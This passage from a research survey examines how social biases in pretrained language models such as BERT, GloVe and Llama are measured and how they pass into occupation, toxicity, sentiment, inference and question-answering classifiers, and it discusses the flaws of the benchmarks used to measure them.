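BERT's score for religion ties for the lowest on StereoSet but is the highest of the nine bias categories on CrowS-Pairs. Both scores come from small samples, with 105 pairs in CrowS-Pairs and items about roughly three religious terms in StereoSet's development set. BERT may well associate Muslims or Jews with particular stereotypes, but these benchmarks cannot show whether its religious bias is greater or smaller than its gender bias.

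### A distribution over many contexts

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, returned to cosines but dropped the templates. They took vectors for each test word from sentences in which people had actually used it, calculated the effect size of the association test, and repeated this with other sentences. The result is a distribution of effect sizes instead of a single number. They summarised it with a random-effects model, a statistical method for combining studies whose true effects may differ:

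combined effect = Σ vᵢ × ESᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

ESᵢ is the effect size in sample i, Vᵢ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and σ² is the variation between contexts. If three equally precise samples gave effect sizes of −0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the combined effect would be 0.4. A researcher who used only the first sample would have reported a small bias in the wrong direction, as may have happened with some of the fixed templates.

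Guo and Caliskan found every bias they tested for, with the greatest overall magnitude in ELMo, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. The templates of May and colleagues had given ELMo a career–family effect of −0.38, the reverse of the usual stereotype, so the choice of sentences can make the same model appear unbiased or the most biased of the group. Because pooling many samples makes even small average effects statistically significant, the effect sizes are more informative than the p-values.

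The method also let them study people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. In all the models, the largest biases were against African American women and Mexican American women. Some of the associations did not appear for the ethnic group or for women in general. Of the 92 tests from 2019, 21 covered such combinations, and these also showed stronger effects for people in two minority groups than for either group alone.

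*Unequal Representations* (2020) suggests why ordinary tests miss this. It compared patterns of similarity among word vectors and found that both GloVe and BERT represent "female" as implicitly White and "Black" as implicitly masculine. A test that uses "women" for gender and "Black people" for race may therefore reveal little about Black women with either term.

### Faulty sentence pairs

It is often unclear what the items in these benchmarks measure. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined samples of 100 items from several benchmarks and recorded any faults that caused this problem. The StereoSet item behind the title is meant to test racial bias, but it opens with a sentence about liking salmon from Norway (misspelled), followed by two sentences about an exchange student. Only 3% of the sampled CrowS-Pairs items had no faults. In the StereoSet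 samples, 6% of the within-sentence items and none of the items with a next sentence were free of faults.

Some faults are minor, such as typing errors and inconsistent capitals. Ignoring those raises the shares only to 7% for CrowS-Pairs and to 10% and 9% for the two parts of StereoSet. Other faults affect the meaning of the result:

- The pair may not concern a disadvantaged group. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish racehorse with an American one.
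- The two groups may not be alternatives. One pair contrasts "Latino" with "American", and "white" replaces "poor" in 18 pairs.
- One version may be illogical. "Vince was poor so he had very little money" makes sense, while the version with "rich" does not.
- One version may be unnatural. English speakers rarely mention that someone is White, so "little white Drew" is an odd phrase whatever the rest of the sentence says.

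Nangia and colleagues had reported that crowd workers judged 80% of a CrowS-Pairs sample valid, compared with 62% for StereoSet. These figures differ so much from Blodgett and colleagues' results because the crowd workers mainly had to agree that one sentence was more stereotypical than the other, whereas Blodgett and colleagues counted any flaw that could affect the measurement.

Random errors would make a biased model look less biased by pulling its score towards 50, so a high rate of faults does not by itself explain why BERT scores above 50. The illogical and unnatural pairs are more worrying because they can push the score upwards. Any model that has learned what "poor" means will choose the first sentence about Vince, and the benchmark counts this as a stereotype. Better language models may make such choices more often, which could partly explain why RoBERTa and ALBERT score higher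 than BERT and why stereotype scores on StereoSet rise with language ability.

Blodgett and colleagues also questioned the scoring. Neither team explained in detail why an unbiased model should choose the stereotype half the time, and the scores weight every pair equally, whether it is about bureaucrats or terrorism. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that tests built from short, isolated sentences also miss biases that emerge only over a longer passage.

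### New wording and new scoring rules

If a CrowS-Pairs score reflects what BERT associates with a group, rewording the stereotype should not change the result. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Pseudo-log-likelihood Bias Measures for Masked Language Models*. They paraphrased the descriptions in the first 100 pairs by hand and kept the group words, which gave 383 new pairs. For example, "bad at saving money" became "bad at pinching pennies". They then recorded how often a model still favoured the same side of the pair.

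Across five models, agreement ranged from 57% for MPNet to 75% for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. For gender, it was 67% for BERT and 38% for ALBERT. The differences in score within a pair were usually tiny, so a small change of wording could reverse them. For example, ALBERT scored a sentence about a man who had "attacked" a girl higher when the man was Black. The same was true with "assaulted", but with "ambushed" the score was higher when the man was White.

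The result for a single pair is therefore close to worthless. The overall percentage may still be useful, because an average over 1,508 pairs can be stable even when many individual results reverse. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya report how often the individual results agreed but do not test whether the average changed.

Changing the scoring rule changes the average score. *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality* (Zalkikar and Chandra, 2024) applied several rules to the same BERT model and the same CrowS-Pairs sentences. The original rule gave 60.5. A rule by Kaneko and Bollegala, which hides nothing and scores every word, gave 48.3, slightly on the anti-stereotypical side. Its supporters argue that hiding words introduces distortions. But BERT learned mostly to predict hidden words, not visible ones, and the rule also scores the group words, which Nangia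 and colleagues had deliberately left out. Four further rules gave scores between 58.9 and 61.1, so the low score is the exception, but the data don't show which rule is right.

Zalkikar and Chandra also ran a more encouraging check. They trained four models further on either the stereotypical or the less stereotypical halves of the pairs, and asked whether each rule detected the change. The original rule got the direction right about 94% of the time and Kaneko and Bollegala's about 93%, while the new rules were right in 99% to 100% of cases. The scores do respond to a large change in what a model has learned, then, even if their absolute values mean little. (It was an easy test, because the models had trained on the same sentences that the researchers used to score them.)

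### Entailment against probability

All these scores depend on how probable a sentence is, which differs from what a classifier does. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, compared them with a measure based on a classification task. They rewrote an existing benchmark of stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey as a test of whether one sentence implies another. For example, neither "Sarah is pansexual" nor "Sarah is straight" implies "Sarah lacks moral fiber". The bias score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives implication a higher probability for the minority identity than for the majority one.

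Because both tests use the same stereotypes, differences in content cannot explain a disagreement between them. Felkner and colleagues also tested versions of each model further trained on tweets from the LGBTQ+ community to try to reduce the bias. The table gives their results for four versions of BERT, where "cased" means the model distinguishes capital letters.

| Version of BERT | Probability score | Probability score after training on tweets | Entailment score | Entailment score after training on tweets |
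|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, uncased | 74.5 | 41.1 | 62.5 | 51.4 |
| Base, cased | 64.4 | 57.8 | 51.3 | 49.3 |
| Large, uncased | 64.1 | 43.2 | 69.4 | 65.5 |
| Large, cased | 70.7 | 56.9 | 63.2 | 70.7 |

Before the extra training, the large uncased model has the lowest probability score and the highest entailment score. Afterward, its probability score falls below 50, which suggests the bias has gone, but its entailment score barely changes. Across BERT and RoBERTa models, one measure never accounted for more than 33% of the variation in the other.

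The entailment measure is no more trustworthy. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning its probabilities into a score, and only five of the 28 possible pairs of scores were at least moderately consistent, meaning that one accounted for more than half the variation in the other. Both kinds of test were also sensitive to how the majority group was named, such as "cis" or "cisgender". A model needs fine-tuning before it can judge whether one sentence implies another, and they fine-tuned each model only once. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the fine-tuning data or from chance rather than from a fault in the probability score.

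### Which findings recur

The most consistent finding is that BERT associates men and women with different kinds of work and interests. This appears in the pronoun probabilities and in the distributions over natural sentences, and both crowd-written benchmarks also find gender bias more broadly. Negative stereotypes about sexual minorities also recur. BERT scores 67.9 on the CrowS-Pairs items about sexual orientation, and all four original versions in the last table score above 50 on both measures, though one only just. Racial bias appears in most tests that use individual words or probabilities, but not in the sentence vectors of May and colleagues. These methods have different weaknesses, so when they find bias in the same direction, it is unlikely to be an artefact in every case. The evidence mostly covers the English language and American stereotypes, and *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026)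 notes that research on gender bias is still heavily skewed towards English.

The size of the bias is much less certain. The measured size and the ranking of models or groups depend on the test's sentences, its names for the groups and its scoring rule. A developer who uses one test to choose the least biased pretrained model, or to show that a correction worked, could easily reach the opposite conclusion with another test.

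## Which text classifiers have been found to treat groups unequally?

Researchers have found clear cases of unequal treatment in classifiers that predict occupations, flag toxic comments, rate sentiment and judge whether one sentence implies another. These studies tested finished classifiers, whereas tests of a pretrained model can only suggest what a classifier built on it will do.

The source of the inequality is harder to identify. A fine-tuned classifier learns from both general pretraining text and the labelled examples for its task, and it could learn to link nursing with women from either. Showing that the pretrained model is responsible requires a further comparison, such as testing the same classifier before and after removing an association from its word vectors, and few of the studies include one.

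### Occupations in biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected the biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They removed the first sentence of each biography and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The 28 occupations range from professor, with 118,400 biographies, to rapper, with 1,406. They took each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography and recorded it only as female or male.

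The study compared classifiers using three representations of the biographies. The first was a bag-of-words, which lists the words that occur in a text and involves no pretraining. The second was the average of the words' fastText vectors. The third passed the same vectors in order through a recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time. The researchers trained each classifier on the full biographies, and again after deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

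With the full text, the bag-of-words classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 11.6% of those it correctly identified. Across occupations, the larger the share of women in a job, the more the gap in true positive rates tended to favour women.

| Representation | Correlation of the gap with women's share of the job | Same correlation without names and pronouns | Predictions that change when the gender words change |
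|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged fastText vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| fastText vectors in a recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

To calculate the flip rate in the last column, the researchers removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", leaving the rest of each biography unchanged. Some of the resulting changes in predicted occupation follow familiar stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier recognised only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models.

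Deleting the gender words made the gaps smaller and barely affected accuracy, but some large gaps remained. One reason is that other words also reveal gender. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, a classifier still predicted gender from the remaining text with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful words included "women", "husband" and "mother". Some of the remaining gaps may also arise because women and men can have different specialisms within an occupation. For example, the biography of a surgeon who mainly treats women may look less like those of most surgeons.

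Small gaps could also add up. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds of selection in which only the people the classifier recognised advanced, and the smaller group's share kept shrinking. The simulation assumes that every round uses the same kind of classifier and that nothing else affects who gets through, so it illustrates the danger but does not forecast real hiring outcomes.

These results show that the classifiers treat groups unequally, but do not establish that pretraining is the cause. The bag-of-words classifier uses no pretrained vectors and has much the same pattern of gaps, so the imbalance in the training biographies is enough to produce that pattern. Averaging fastText vectors more than doubled the flip rate, but the recurrent network used the same vectors and had the lowest rate.

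One observation does point to the vectors. The recurrent network that had trained without pronouns still gave a lot of weight to "she" when the word appeared in the test biographies. It had never met "she" in a training biography, so it could only have treated the word as informative because of its fastText vector, which resembles those of words the network had seen. (The weight a network gives a word is only a rough guide to how much the word affects its prediction.)

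### Newer models on the same biographies

Researchers still use this dataset, so it offers a way to check whether newer models do better. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, trained a small network on vectors from BERT, and then on vectors from SFR-Embedding-2_R. This embedding model is based on the language model Mistral-7B and led a major benchmark of embeddings in July 2024. They summarised the 28 gaps by their root mean square:

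overall gap = √(sum of the squared gaps / 28)

Squaring stops gaps that favour women from cancelling those that favour men, and gives large gaps more weight.

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy | Overall gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.3% | 14.9 |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 85.5% | 13.9 |

The newer vectors cut errors by almost a fifth but the gap by only about 7%. The one-point difference is also not much larger than the variation between repeated runs with BERT, which had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On this evidence, better representations have made the classifier more accurate but have done little to make it treat groups more equally.

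A language model can also do the task without training on biographies, by answering a question about a person's job. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tested four open models this way, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They took 270 biographies for each occupation, half about women and half about men, removed the names and pronouns, and inserted each of 470 first names in turn. This produced 3,553,200 questions per model. Every name appeared in the same biographies, so any difference in how often a model identifies the occupation correctly comes from the name.

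Llama-3.1-8B recognized dietitians more often when their biographies had names that belong mostly to women, and pastors more often when the names belong mostly to men. The correlation between the share of women among people with a name and the recognition rate for that name was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors. These correlations measure how consistently recognition follows the gender of the name, not how many people would get a wrong label. In one example, the biography describes a sports fan who writes daily Christian devotions for other fans. The model correctly answered "pastor" when the name was Luis, Logan or Jerre, but "journalist" when it was Alejandra, Khadijah or Margarete.

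This is stronger evidence about the source of the bias than the original experiment. An and colleagues supplied no labelled biographies, so an imbalance in the task data cannot explain the results. The bias was already in the models, though it could have come from pretraining or from later training to follow instructions.

The study also measured how feminine each name was in the model's internal vectors, using a gender direction like that of Bolukbasi and colleagues. In most occupations with a clear bias, the model gave the correct job a higher probability when the name's vector leaned towards the gender that the bias favoured. Across occupations, the strength of this relationship correlated with the bias in recognition at 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. But the internal measure did not show the bias for nurses and journalists, and it suggested biases for physicians and accountants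 that did not appear in the predictions. It would therefore be an unreliable substitute for testing the predictions directly.

All four models are small by current standards, with at most 8 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently. The results are also hard to compare with other recent work because researchers measure different things. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference in how often a classifier predicts a label for each group, whether or not the predictions are right. If women are 90% of the dietitians in a dataset, even a perfect classifier will label more women than men as dietitians, so it will have a gap by this measure but a true positive rate gap of zero.

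### Toxic comments

Toxicity filters have a different problem, in that they can treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. Dixon and colleagues published an early demonstration of this in 2018. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the finding as disproportionately high false positive rates for words such as "gay" and "homosexual". Such a filter might delete a man's post announcing his gay brother's wedding.

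The labelled comments alone could cause a high false positive rate on comments that mention a group. If people often use "gay" as an insult in the training comments and seldom use it neutrally, a classifier can reduce its errors by treating the word as toxic. So although the high rate is clear evidence of unequal treatment, it does not show that a pretrained model passed on a stereotype.

Toxicity scores also depend on which individual a comment mentions. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, including Reddit and Facebook pages about politicians. They replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time. On average, a comment's highest and lowest toxicity scores differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A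 sentiment model's scores varied more, by an average of 0.36 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a separate example, the toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69.

Whether such differences matter depends on where a moderator sets the threshold for deleting a comment. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the set of comments above the threshold before the replacement, A, with the set above it afterwards, B:

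label distance = 1 − (number of comments in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

Suppose a filter flags ten comments before a replacement and ten after it, and eight are the same. That makes 12 different comments, so the distance is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. In the experiment, the distance ranged from about 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold. Scores tended to change more for comments that started with low toxicity scores, so people who write fairly mild comments may be the most exposed to arbitrary decisions.

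Some sensitivity to names is reasonable, because comparing someone to Hitler, unlike comparing them to Gandhi, is an insult. The experiment also used the names of famous people, and it did not compare ethnic groups or test where the associations came from. It shows that a toxicity model can learn an association with a name, which is one way group bias could arise, but it does not show that the model was biased against any group.

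### Sentiment

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote 8,640 short English sentences to test for gender and racial bias in sentiment analysis, and ran them through more than 200 emotion-prediction systems from many different teams. Several systems consistently gave slightly higher scores to sentences about one gender or race. The study compared finished systems, so it could not show which part of each system was responsible.

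Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019), in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, addressed pretraining more directly. They combined 20 pairs of nouns, such as "this boy" and "this girl", with 20 occupations to make 800 sentences of the form "This girl is a pilot". Each sentence only states a fact, so changing the gender should not change the sentiment. They trained three classifiers on the same movie reviews. The last column of the table gives the average probability of positive sentiment for sentences about women minus that for sentences about men.

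| Classifier | Pretrained part | Accuracy on reviews | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on a bag-of-words | none | 82.7% | +0.035 |
| Recurrent network | GloVe vectors | 84.1% | +0.077 |
| BERT | whole model except the added layer | 93.0% | −0.040 |

All three differences are statistically significant. In the training reviews, 59.9% of sentences with a female noun were positive, compared with 53.5% of those with a male noun, and the two simpler classifiers also score sentences with female nouns as more positive. BERT was trained on the same reviews but scores sentences with male nouns as more positive. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suggest that bias from pretraining may be the reason, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

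The reversal is also less general than it looks, because one word pair accounts for half of BERT's overall gap. The score for "spinster" was 0.404 lower than the score for "bachelor", the largest difference for any pair in BERT. Averaged over 20 pairs, that difference contributes about −0.020 to the gap. "Spinster" has a negative connotation that "bachelor" lacks. BERT may have learned that connotation from pretraining, but this would not show that it rates women lower in general.

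The effect of gender on BERT's scores depended on the occupation. When "person" replaced the occupation, scores were 0.039 higher for women than for men. For flight attendants they were 0.132 lower for women, for bartenders 0.126 lower and for clerks 0.116 lower. BERT also didn't consistently favour people in jobs typical of their gender. Most flight attendants and clerks are women, and the occupation where BERT most favoured women was pilot, a job held mainly by men.

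BERT also rated some occupations far more positively than others for both genders. The average score was 0.99 for scientists and 0.34 for truck drivers, and better-paid jobs tended to have higher scores. Truck drivers also scored lowest in both of the simpler classifiers, so pretraining is probably not the only cause of their low score. The simpler classifiers rated secretaries very highly because the training data included favourable reviews of the 2002 film *Secretary*. BERT did not rate them very highly, so pretraining seems to have helped in this case.

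### Whether one sentence implies another

The best evidence that pretrained vectors can cause bias in a classifier comes from natural language inference. When Dev and colleagues repeated their test of occupations and gender with contextual embeddings, the model using ELMo correctly chose "neutral" for 39.1% of sentence pairs and the model using BERT for 39.7%. GloVe's result was almost the same, so contextual embeddings did not solve the problem.

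These percentages count errors without comparing the groups. A model that always wrongly inferred that an accountant was a man would get the same score as one that made the same number of errors, split evenly between women and men. Individual predictions show the difference between groups better. Given "The driver owns a cabinet", the GloVe model assigned a probability of 0.497 to the sentence implying "The man owns a cabinet". For "The woman owns a cabinet", it assigned 0.040 to implication and 0.654 to contradiction. It also assigned a probability of 0.97 to a sentence about a dishonest person swapping a cap implying that a Muslim person had swapped it.

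Removing the gender direction from GloVe raised the share of correct answers far more than removing a random direction did. Since the labelled training examples stayed the same, the comparison shows that the gender information in the vectors contributed to the errors. The removal did not reduce the model's accuracy on a standard inference test, which was 86.98% before and 87.20% after.

The evidence for BERT is weaker. Removing a gender direction only from the fixed token vectors that BERT starts with reduced the measured bias, but removing it from BERT's full contextual representations did not. This suggests that at least some of the bias enters through the fixed vectors. Changing those vectors did not solve the problem for nationality or religion, partly because BERT often splits the names of these groups into several tokens.

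Recent language models, like BERT, often draw conclusions about a person that the text does not support. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer is "unknown" whenever the text does not identify the person in question. On questions about gender, nationality and religion, the model was right 54.5% of the time when the correct answer was "unknown", compared with 91.2% when the text contained the answer. The tasks are too different to compare these figures directly with BERT's 39.7%, and a wrong answer on BBQ does not necessarily follow a stereotype.

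The researchers then looked for the neurons that contributed most to differences between groups and held their activity constant. The version that worked best on these questions raised accuracy from 54.5% to 74.5% when the right answer was "unknown", and lowered it only from 91.2% to 89.0% when the text gave the answer. The small drop suggests that the change did not simply make the model more willing to answer "unknown". One prompt-based method did cause a larger drop, with accuracies of 87.7% and 73.0% on the two kinds of question. Because the researchers did not train the model on the questions, the result suggests that associations inside it account for some of the errors.

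### People who write in other varieties of English

Tests of group names and pronouns don't measure how well a classifier works for the people who write the text. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies, including one by Sap and colleagues (2019), that found hate-speech classifiers more often label text from areas with mostly Black populations as hate speech. The training labels are a likely source of this bias. A classifier trained on labels from annotators unaware of dialect differences, like those in the experiment that Blodgett and colleagues describe, would repeat the annotators' mistakes even if its pretrained model had no bias.

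Sentiment classifiers can also work unequally across dialects. Leteno and colleagues used a dataset of tweets in African American English and Standard American English, labelled positive or negative. Their ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 72.3% and an overall gap between the two varieties of 38.8 percentage points, far larger than the gap between women and men in the biographies. If one variety appears more often with positive labels in the 100,000 training tweets, the classifier can learn to use dialect as a clue to sentiment. Further tests are therefore needed to attribute the size of the gap to the pretrained vectors.

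To separate the effect of grammar from differences in topic, Ziems and colleagues wrote rules that introduce 189 grammatical features of 50 varieties of English into ordinary sentences. One rule turns "He speaks English" into "He speak English". Their program applies a feature more often if it is more common in the variety. Seventy-two speakers checked about 19,000 pairs of sentences, and for every tested rule, a majority judged the result correct in more than 80% of cases. The rewriting is meant to preserve the meaning and thus the correct answer, so a drop in a model's performance should come from the grammar.

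In the main experiment, a model answered questions about passages of text. The researchers rewrote the questions but not the passages, so the task resembled a speaker of Indian English searching documents written in Standard American English. The table gives F1 scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how well the words of the model's answer match those of the correct answer.

| Variety of English in the questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
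|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 77.2 | 81.8 |
| Chicano | 76.6 | 81.5 |
| Appalachian | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| Urban African American | 71.2 | 76.6 |
| Indian | 70.8 | 76.1 |
| Singapore | 61.5 | 68.8 |

RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on every variety and had slightly smaller gaps, but its score still fell by 5.2 points on questions in African American English and by 13 points on those in Singapore English. Some errors reversed the meaning of a question, as when a double negative led a model to change a correct "yes" to "no". Models also sometimes answered a yes-or-no question with a noun because the question lacked a word such as "did" or "is".

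The rules probably exaggerate some of the gaps because they insert more dialect features than people normally use. When speakers of Indian English corrected the rewritten questions, BERT scored 72.3 instead of 70.8, still well below the 77.2 for Standard American English. The test is too easy in another way, because it changes grammar but leaves out most differences in vocabulary.

Larger models did not reliably close the gap. In a second task, models translated questions into database queries, and the researchers checked whether each query returned the right result. The databases contain no dialect, so the difficulty must lie in understanding the question. The smaller version of the T5 model got 59.8% of queries right for Standard American English and 54.6% for African American English. A much larger version got 75.6% and 66.9%, so it was more accurate for both varieties, but the gap between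 them grew from 5.2 to 8.7 points. Machine translation into German was also worse from African American English. The larger of two models scored 34.2, compared with 42.6 from Standard American English, on a scale that compares its output with a human translation.

Pretraining may contribute to these gaps, since the filters developers use to select training text can exclude less common varieties of English. But the labelled examples were also in Standard American English. Training BERT on questions rewritten in the relevant variety raised its score from 71.2 to 75.3 for African American English and from 61.5 to 74.7 for Singapore English. The pretrained model could therefore learn to handle these varieties from the task data. The remaining gap could still come from pretraining, but testing this would require comparing models pretrained on different mixtures of dialects.

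## By what routes can bias pass from a pretrained model into a classifier?

A classifier may use a direction in its vectors that encodes a social group as a feature, or rely on clues such as hobbies that reveal the group indirectly. It may have poor vectors for names and dialects that were rare in pretraining. It may also learn from labels that already favour one group. These four routes should produce different test results, which helps identify the source of a classifier's bias.

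### A group direction used as a feature

Suppose the vector x for a text is the sum of its content and a group component:

x = c + a g

Here c is the content, g is a group direction of length 1, such as the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and a measures how far the text lies along it. A linear classifier with weights w gives the text the score

w · x = w · c + a (w · g)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability.

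Suppose a filter estimates the probability that an employer would interview an applicant. Based on its content alone, one CV gets a probability of 0.60, which corresponds to a score of ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405. If w · g is 0.8, and a is 0.5 for a man's name and −0.5 for a woman's, then a man's name raises the score by 0.4 and a woman's lowers it by 0.4. The same CV then gets a probability of 0.69 with a man's name and 0.50 with a woman's, so with a cut-off of 0.55 only the man gets an interview.

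An association test on the pretrained model estimates something like a, but w · g depends on the finished classifier. Even a strongly gendered embedding does no harm by this route if w · g is zero, while a slight lean is enough to do harm if w · g is large. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear models fitted by least squares. Switching the gender cues in a set of texts changes the prediction by s · w on average, where s is the average change in the vectors.

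The weight on g can differ from zero even if the labels are fair. One reason is that g can overlap with a direction the classifier needs for its task. If the pretrained model places surgical terms closer to male words, the direction that separates surgeons from nurses has a component along g, and a classifier that learns this direction can also put some weight on g.

Another reason is that fine-tuning may leave old weights in place. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this for a linear classifier, where each training example changes the weights by a multiple of its own vector:

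change in w ∝ (correct label − predicted probability) × x

If no new example has any component along g, training never changes w · g, the classifier's weight along g. To test this idea, the researchers pretrained a model to label photographs of faces as old or young, using data in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young. They then retrained its last layer on women's faces only, half of them old. The model was still more likely to call men old, and it remained biased after retraining on equal numbers of men and women in both age groups.

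In a related experiment with artificial marks on the images, less of the bias transferred when all the layers could change, and balanced data then removed it. Letting all the layers change is closer to how developers usually fine-tune BERT. The layer they add starts with random weights, so any bias left over from pretraining has to be in the layers below it.

If bias passes by this route, swapping a name or pronoun should shift scores in a consistent direction, and removing g from the vectors should reduce the shift. Dev and colleagues' experiments on GloVe fit the second prediction. However, when they removed a direction from BERT's full contextual representations, bias did not fall, which suggests that a single direction is too simple to describe bias in a fine-tuned BERT.

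### Proxies for the group

Deleting names and pronouns removes the group component only if nothing else in the text reveals the group. A women's college, a netball team or a phrase typical of the group can act as a proxy. Pretraining makes proxies easier for a classifier to use because it gives related clues similar vectors. A classifier that has learned to mark down CVs mentioning softball may also mark down those mentioning netball, even if "netball" never appeared in its labelled examples. A bag-of-words classifier would have to learn each clue separately.

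Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys measured how much gender information remains after explicit cues are removed. They used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a biography and structured data such as education and experience. A small network predicted the applicant's gender from the structured data and a vector of the biography produced by one of nine pretrained models. With the original biographies, accuracy ranged from 96.9% to 99.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without names, pronouns and titles, it ranged from 74.5% for fastText to 80.2% for the larger of two OpenAI embedding models, with BERT at 77.4%.

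Isley and colleagues got a similar result with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They used the same OpenAI model to turn each applicant's CV, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation into vectors, from which a linear model predicted gender. Its AUC was 99.6% on unaltered applications, in which names and pronouns reveal gender, and 81.2% after the researchers obscured the explicit cues. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing again gives 50%.

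Swapping names and pronouns cannot detect bias that passes through proxies. If a program first removes every cue that the swap would change, the flip rate is always zero, but the classifier can still score women lower based on the remaining words. A test for proxies therefore has to compare the classifier's results on real texts from each group, for example its true positive rates.

Amazon abandoned a recruiting model that marked down CVs containing terms such as "women's". The bias is usually attributed to the hiring records the model learned from, but Isley and colleagues point out that missing information could have had the same effect. If women and men differ on average in something relevant to the job, and the vectors fail to capture it, the model can use gender as a substitute.

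This seems to have happened in their own data, to the disadvantage of men. The researchers trained a model on the admissions officers' actual scores (from 4 to 20), then switched the gender cues in the applications. Predicted scores were 0.67 points lower on average for the male versions. The bias almost disappeared when the model was also given a broader set of facts about each applicant, so the officers' scores were probably not the cause.

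One way to remove proxies is adversarial training, which Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested on the same CVs. A shared network feeds two outputs, one for the hiring score and one for gender. The gender output learns to predict gender, but the software reverses the sign of the corrections from this output before they reach the shared network. The shared network therefore learns to discard whatever helps to predict gender.

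The researchers trained all their models on scores that favoured men. They then took the 100 applicants with the best unbiased scores and counted how many appeared in each model's top 100. The table gives the shares for vectors from RoBERTa.

| Biographies | Training | Men found | Women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 89.8% | 35.3% |
| Original | adversarial | 89.8% | 68.6% |
| Explicit cues removed | ordinary | 79.6% | 66.7% |
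| Explicit cues removed | adversarial | 87.8% | 62.7% |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap between women and men for all nine pretrained models on the original biographies, but on the edited ones it narrowed the gap for five and widened it for four. The top 100 includes only about 50 applicants of each gender, so one person changes a figure by 2 points, and some of these differences may be due to chance. For eight of the nine models, deleting the cues and using ordinary training left a smaller gap than adversarial training on the original text.

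### Names and dialects that are rare in pretraining

BERT has single tokens for common words and builds the rest from pieces. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives the example of "doing", which might be a single token, while "doin" becomes "do" and "in". A model must then learn what the combination means, often from few examples. If bias enters this way, a classifier should make more errors on text by people who use less common spellings, though not necessarily errors that follow a stereotype, and training on more of their text should reduce those errors.

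In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) found that female and non-White names were less common in the training text of BERT and three other models. Rarer names had more similar vectors across different sentences, with a correlation between frequency and similarity as strong as −0.763. A rare name's vector therefore mostly reflects the few training contexts in which the name appeared.

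In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the effect of splitting a name into several tokens from the effect of the name's associations. Among 5,748 American first names, those typical of White people and of men were more likely to be single tokens in BERT. An and Rudinger then fine-tuned BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations and inserted 686 names, grouped by race, gender and number of tokens. For each name, they recorded which words in a wrong answer tended to make BERT choose it. With "Nichelle" in the question, for instance, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

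In most comparisons, these records identified a name's group almost perfectly, which they could not have done if the name made no difference. Splitting names into several tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because single-token names of Black women were fully distinguishable from single-token names of White women. Splitting does seem to have some effect, since names of the same race and gender but different numbers of tokens were also distinguishable. The experiment shows that BERT treats the names differently, but it does not show that BERT treats one group worse.

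A name's popularity may matter more than the number of tokens in it. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked five small chat models which of two names best fitted a sentence such as "___ just celebrated a 45th birthday". All five tended to choose the more popular name, and three tended to choose the name more typical of White people, while the number of tokens made no clear difference. But a forced choice between names differs greatly from a classifier's task, and a name's popularity is closely tied to how often it appeared in a model's training data.

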